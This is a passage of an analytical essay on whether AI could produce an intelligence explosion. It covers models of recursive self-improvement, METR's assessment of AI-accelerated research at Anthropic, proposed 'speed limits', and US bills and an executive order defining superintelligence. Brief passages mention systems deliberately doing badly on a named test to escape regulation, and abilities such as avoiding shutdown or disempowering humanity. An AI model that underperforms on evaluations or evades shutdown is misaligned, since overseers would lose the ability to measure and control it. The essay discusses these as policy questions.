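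To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the research goes twice as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. The dividing line is r = 1. This table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

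| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Software can't improve forever, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation and any set of data contains only so much to learn. The last row doesn't include such a limit, so it leads to infinitely good software after about 3.4 years. If the limit were ten doublings away, software would improve about a thousandfold in 3.3 years and then stop. Whether that produced a superintelligence would depend on how far the limit was above human ability.

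### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes 0.61 times as long. Researchers estimate r by comparing how much algorithms improved in the past with how much research went into them. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, and r may fall as the easier improvements run out.

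In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They are especially uncertain how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. One of them explains in a comment on the paper that he interviewed people and asked them to guess how far software might surpass the brain's efficiency.

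Doubling A also does not mean doubling intelligence. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold increase might bring. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers as good as the best human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The gap between each of these and the best human expert would also be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

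The larger numbers and higher speed are Bostrom's collective and speed forms of superintelligence. The threefold gap is a gain in quality and would exceed the AI Futures Project's threshold of twice the gap, at least for AI research. But r is estimated from measured gains in efficiency, and the estimate doesn't show how many of those gains would become better thinking.

### The part that can't be sped up

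In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the rest comes to take up most of the time. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming in one day, the project takes 21 days, which is 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it can be at most five times as fast unless the experiments also speed up.

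This would change the outcome of the simple model. If research could never go more than five times as fast as today, then once it reached that speed, each doubling would take longer than the last, even with r = 2. Software would keep improving, but there would be no explosion.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine two such bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They find possible workarounds for both. For instance, an algorithm that learns as much from half the computation also halves the computation needed for later experiments, so the 20 days of waiting could shrink. Researchers can also try ideas on small models first, although some that work on small models fail on large ones.

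Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, so millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing machines. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the two became complements, meaning that more of one achieves little without more of the other. The same data therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether useful experiments have to be as large as the leading models.

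### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would continue for long enough. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he considers the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than humans. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't supply it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

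- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One slow part of the process can hold back the rest.
- Computers need energy and materials, and physics limits how small their components can be.
- Ability usually grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it.

For the first of these, Thorstad cites economists' work on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore achieved much less, but this doesn't show that a feedback loop would slow down. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor numbers doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. If effort grew steadily, total research grew about as fast, so each doubling of research brought about five doublings of transistor numbers, which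 makes r about 5. This figure doesn't carry over to AI, because chips are not software and their designers also needed new factories, but it does show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

Thorstad's point about ability is harder to answer. Over several decades, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in chess ratings. An optimist can reply that this depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But the feedback loop depends mainly on how much faster a better AI does AI research, which neither scale measures.

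Physical limits would eventually end any explosion, but Thorstad would need to show that they lie close to human ability. The chess results suggest that they don't for at least one difficult mental task. His bottlenecks are a stronger objection, for the reasons Amdahl gave. Thorstad is right that neither Good nor Chalmers had much evidence for sustained acceleration, and later estimates of r are too uncertain to provide it. The objection is weaker against people who claim only that AI will substantially speed up AI research, because some measurements now support that claim.

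### Counting what Claude does

Anthropic has published more figures than any other company on how it uses AI in its own research. In one programming task, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in 2026.

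This is rapid progress on a real part of AI research, but the task resembles chess, because Claude can try one change after another and find out at once whether the code runs faster. The code that trains Anthropic's largest models also has less room for improvement, since engineers have already spent years making it efficient. So a 52-fold gain on the test doesn't mean Anthropic could train its next model 52 times as fast.

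A second, broader measure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how Claude rates its own work.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74%. Similarly, Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If programming were half of the work and really went eight times as fast, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be longer than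 necessary or not worth writing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results of both projects. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two case studies can't show how often agents fail, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. But the results suggest that choosing what to test and recognising a worthwhile result were harder for AI than writing the code. If people have to keep doing those parts, those parts are the fifth of the work that can't be sped up.

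The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that if AI were already dramatically accelerating AI research, models should be improving at an accelerating rate. He couldn't find this acceleration in the public data, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Model improvement is the right kind of evidence to look for, because a company can write eight times as much code without getting better models any sooner. However, Naam could see only the models that companies had chosen to describe.

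### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

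Using interviews and other internal evidence, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A company can also make faster progress by buying more computers, but METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

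According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

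Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

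Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

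Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, though not by much:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
| Autumn | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times |

The system cards are the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. That partly answers Naam, but relies on data he can't see.

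The August report also had a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

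The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

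### A faster pace or an accelerating one?

An intelligence explosion would require the pace of AI research to keep increasing, not just double once. If AI tools made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive but then provided no further gains, the company would make two years of progress at the old pace every year, or six in three years. If the pace instead doubled every year, it would make two, then four, then eight, for a total of 14. The two cases look the same after the first year, so METR's headline figure, which covers only about a year, can't be used to distinguish them.

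*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. The answer depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The paper calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of all its steps.

In the simple model, the first elasticity is r, which we can suppose is 1.2. The second is how much faster research goes when AI improves. If AI did all the research, the second elasticity would be 1 and the product of the two elasticities would be 1.2, so progress would accelerate. But people still do much of the work, so suppose the second elasticity is 0.5, which makes the product 0.6. Each doubling of software quality then takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but research goes only 1.41 times as fast, so the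 doubling takes 1.26 times as long. The same r can therefore produce a slowdown now and an explosion later, when AI does more of the research.

A rough calculation that Cunningham and colleagues published in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, suggests that current feedback loops are too weak to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a loop that cannot sustain acceleration can still make progress considerably faster than it would be without AI.

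*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar threshold and adds a delay between improving an AI and using it to make the next improvement. In this model, the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. A company can progress rapidly because it has bought more computers, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining can look slow at first because each round takes months. The best evidence would be data on whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next round, but nobody has published enough to show that.

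METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would halt progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. For now, AI is mostly speeding up human researchers, so the loop Good described is not yet closed.

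### How soon, and how large a gap?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's measure of the work Claude leads and finds it plausible that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. On 28 September, more than twenty researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a more cautious paper. It reports that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

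All of these forecasts assume that a recent trend will continue, and Todd's relies on a measure that started below 1% in February. The rise from 1% to 26% may have come from the work that was easiest to hand over. The last few per cent could take much longer, and by Amdahl's law they would limit the overall speedup most. Cotra's extrapolation also depends on faster AI research leading to superintelligence, but faster research might produce superb AI programmers long before it produced a system that could negotiate a treaty better than anyone alive.

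AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has asked about this gap directly. It told researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. It then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions":

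| Survey | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352 researchers took part) | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 (738 researchers took part) | 10% | 60% |

The figures are median answers. Most of these researchers thought a sudden jump unlikely, but they didn't regard vastly superhuman machines as a fantasy. Their answers are hard to interpret, though, because the question explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that did everyone's job slightly better for a thousandth of the price would count. The question's starting point is also above AGI in the usual sense, since it requires machines to beat human workers at every task.

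Another of the project's questions was about the feedback loop itself, the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, a little over half gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences, which doesn't make them experts on forecasting, and they answered before any of the 2026 measurements.

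### A speed limit on self-improvement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In September, his first concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, and pacing the development of the most advanced models.

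The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the company might lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

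In the simple model with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes 16 days. If each doubling needed help from a new model, a 90-day wait before using each one for research would make that pace impossible, because researchers could start using at most four new models a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so a 14-day wait would have been a fairly short interruption, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have meant developing some of them without help from the previous one.

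Such a rule would slow the loop but might not stop it, since older models could keep working during the wait and each new model could bring a larger improvement. Amodei says that people still need to step in and understand the work when AI helps build its successor, but that this may soon change.

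## Superintelligence in a US bill and a presidential order

A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of it, unlike Amodei's waiting period, which would apply to every new frontier model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote one for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

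The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". With penalties this severe, developers would need to know exactly what the law forbids.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The definition changed during September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This wording would have banned AGI as well, because a system that only matches humans is an AGI in the usual sense. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

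The bill as introduced covers a system only if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also uses "exceeds" rather than "match or exceed".

A system that exactly matched human performance would therefore pass this test, but few systems are likely to do so. If speed and stamina count as cognitive performance, almost any AGI would outperform humans at most tasks, for the reasons Gubrud gave in 1997.

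The bill's test is also very close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If Congress passed the bill, it would permanently ban roughly what OpenAI has been trying to build since 2018. The main difference is that the bill concerns only cognitive performance, so a system that couldn't do physical work could still be illegal.

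Like the charter, the sponsors' wording doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with, or by how much it must beat them. Suppose a company tests a model on 100 mental tasks, and the model beats the median adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 10. The company has built a superintelligence, and its managers may go to prison, if "human" means the median adult, but not if it means the best specialist. US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the managers' lawyers would probably argue that this one is too vague.

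The early summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard. Without such a clause, a company could switch off a few abilities before an inspection and restore them afterwards. But the clause makes it harder to tell whether a model is legal, because a new harness can, without changing the model, raise its score as sharply as Astra's rose on ARC-AGI-3.

### The power to disempower humanity

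A system can also count as a superintelligence under the bill if it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release adds "including by overthrowing the federal government". This is an odd example because people of ordinary intelligence have overthrown many governments without disempowering humanity.

This second test is independent of the first. A system that excelled at hacking and biology but was poor at law, history and most other subjects might meet only the second. A system that beat humans in most fields would meet the first, but it could fail the second if, for instance, it had no way to act outside a sealed computer.

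The bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which explains the last characteristic.

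### The 10^25-operation pause

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. A chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

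The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The threshold is much easier to apply than either test for superintelligence, because a company knows roughly how many operations training will take before it starts but may not know how capable the model will be until afterwards. But the number of operations is a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations as the threshold, and GPT-4 is not generally considered a superintelligence.

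Better algorithms would also let companies build capable systems below the threshold. If a system needs 4 × 10^25 operations today and the requirement halves every year, an equally capable system would need only 5 × 10^24 in three years, half the threshold. The threshold would then cover an older model but miss a newer one that could do far more, so it makes sense as a trigger for a temporary pause but not as a definition of superintelligence.

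Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after the election. Unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

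### An order that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that prosperity would come partly from "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence". President Donald Trump had said the day before that the United States should use "superintelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios may therefore have meant AI in general rather than superintelligence in the usual sense, which doesn't exist.

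Trump made this official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in non-statutory documents, including letters, reports and websites. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the new terms the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code.

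That definition is very broad. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as any machine that pursues goals set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that affect a real or virtual environment. Such systems take in information about an environment, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to produce options. An online shop's product recommender does all of this. It records what customers buy, finds that people who buy tents often buy sleeping bags, and shows sleeping bags to the next person who buys a tent. A federal agency that wrote a report about the recommender would therefore have to call it a super intelligence.

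The order has little immediate legal effect. It changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Even so, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun changing its terminology. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns of complications if federal terms come to differ from those in state laws and international standards.

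Politicians are already confusing two senses of "superintelligence." Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," using the word for AI as a whole. Casar, who was using it for the systems his bill would ban, answered that superintelligence could kill countless people and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Trump may well be willing to encourage those systems too, but his remark doesn't establish that.

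The order could matter more if it leads to a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. It gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, and the order does not require it to.

On the day of that deadline, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Trump didn't specify who would have to use the term or in which documents. The SEC regulates what public companies tell investors, so he may have meant company filings, but the commission does not appear to have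 proposed such a rule. If it did, and kept the order's definition, a retailer might have to use the term when telling investors about a system that recommends tents to customers.

### A campaign, an earlier bill and a contract

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and clearer than the Sanders–Casar bill about which humans the AI is compared with. "Significantly" is still vague, but that matters less in a petition than in a criminal law.

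A month earlier, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the Act's definition of superintelligence includes both superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. Bostrom's definition does not require this autonomy. A machine that gave far better answers than any human expert, but acted only when asked a question, could be a superintelligence under his definition but not the Act's.

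The Act sets its threshold for an "advanced" system at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition later (ETO AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The government could then lower the number as algorithms improved, although Congress would have to approve the change.

The term AGI has caused similar trouble in a contract. Under OpenAI's early arrangement with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting technology. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion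 in profits. Accountants can apply that test, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since a very successful advertising program might pass and a machine that cured every disease for free would fail.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once an independent panel of experts verified a claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they replaced that condition with a date, so the payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes. Brockman's remark in September that AGI had arrived therefore had no effect on the payments.

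### Three systems under each definition

The table applies these definitions to a shop's product recommender, GPT-6 Astra, and an imaginary machine that meets Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence.

| Definition | Product recommender | GPT-6 Astra | Bostrom's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | no | arguably | yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill: exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | no | depends on which humans | yes |
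| Sanders–Casar bill: could destroy or disempower humanity | no | nobody has shown that it could | probably |
| Executive Order 14434 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal Act | no | probably not | only if it can also work autonomously for long periods |
| Statement on Superintelligence | no | no | yes |
| OpenAI–Microsoft: AGI by the reported profit test | only if it could earn enough | only if it could earn enough | only if it could earn enough |
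| Sanders–Casar pause: 10^25 operations | no | almost certainly | only if its training used that much computing |

Of these definitions, only the executive order's covers an ordinary product recommender as a superintelligence. Most of the others give the same result for the recommender and for Bostrom's machine, which are the easy cases. The results differ most for Astra, and of the three systems' makers, only Astra's would need legal advice.

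Whether Astra meets the bill's first test also depends on how finely a court divides up the tasks, as does a system's grade on Google DeepMind's scale. A statute could avoid this by listing the domains and naming an official test, but developers would then know which test to have their systems deliberately do badly on to stay outside the definition.

The profit test depends only on what a system could earn. The operation threshold depends on how much computing went into training, so it would miss a superintelligence trained very efficiently.

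### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to us

The disempowerment test seems to avoid these arguments about intelligence. A law on explosives can ban a substance for what it does, without a theory of chemistry. A law on AI could similarly ban systems that can do certain kinds of harm, without anyone having to decide whether they are smarter than a lawyer or a chess champion.

This works best for specific abilities. Researchers could ask 100 untrained people to attempt a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles one step in making a weapon, giving half the AI and half only a search engine. If 20 of the 50 with the AI succeeded and five of the others did, the AI would have raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. The law would still have to specify how large an increase was too much, because a good chemistry textbook would produce some increase too.

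Other precursor abilities need careful definitions. A poker program that bluffs is literally deceiving humans, and a spam filter that learns from each message is in a sense modifying its own functions. The bill was presumably not meant to cover either.

Nobody can test directly whether a system could disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to infer it from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion, planning and avoiding shutdown. To combine the results, they would have to decide how much weight to give each ability and how much of it is enough, the same difficulty as in measuring intelligence.

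Whether a system counts as a superintelligence under the bill also depends on the rest of the world. If every power company fixed the weaknesses that a system could exploit, it might stop qualifying even though the system itself had not changed. It might qualify again if someone gave it a bank account. This is reasonable in a safety law, since the danger depends on such things, but it is a strange way to define a kind of intellect.

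Defining superintelligence by dangerous abilities is therefore more useful for regulation than for deciding whether the concept is grounded. It also makes the word unnecessary, because Congress can ban systems that resist shutdown or design weapons by naming those abilities. Some proposals already do without the term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Even the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the day of Trump's order, says its controls should apply to every company training and deploying "frontier models".

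### Is the word mainly promotion?

Trump told the UN that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that "superintelligence" "sounds much better". The order gives similar reasons for the new name, citing the technology's "promise" and "limitless opportunities". A White House spokesperson, quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), also defended the name as reflecting the technology's full promise. None of these reasons for liking the name provides a way to tell a superintelligence from any other program. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, concludes that Trump seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning.

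Before the order, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had made a broader complaint about the industry in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term, and that talk of all-powerful machines helps companies attract money and distracts from the harm their products already do. Companies certainly see some value in the word "superintelligence". In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, though it had not built a superintelligence. A company can ask investors for far more money if it says it is building the most powerful technology in history than if it says it is improving office software.

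Opponents of superintelligence can also benefit from using the word too broadly. The early Sanders–Casar summary applied it to systems that only match humans, and voters would probably find a ban on "superintelligence" more reasonable than a ban on machines as capable as an ordinary office worker.

Promotion convincingly explains the use of "superintelligence" in the executive order and in some company names, but it doesn't explain everyone's use of the word. Several current employees of AI companies publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. A permanent ban would cost their employers money, so promotion is unlikely to be their motive. Good and Bostrom also defined the idea decades before anyone could sell it.

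When a company or government uses the word "superintelligence" for promotion, that is not evidence that such a system exists or is near, and its motives have no bearing on whether one is possible. In the early twentieth century, companies sold butter and boot polish under the name "Radium" because the word was fashionable, though the products contained none. Customers had good reason to distrust the labels, but radium was a real element with measurable properties.
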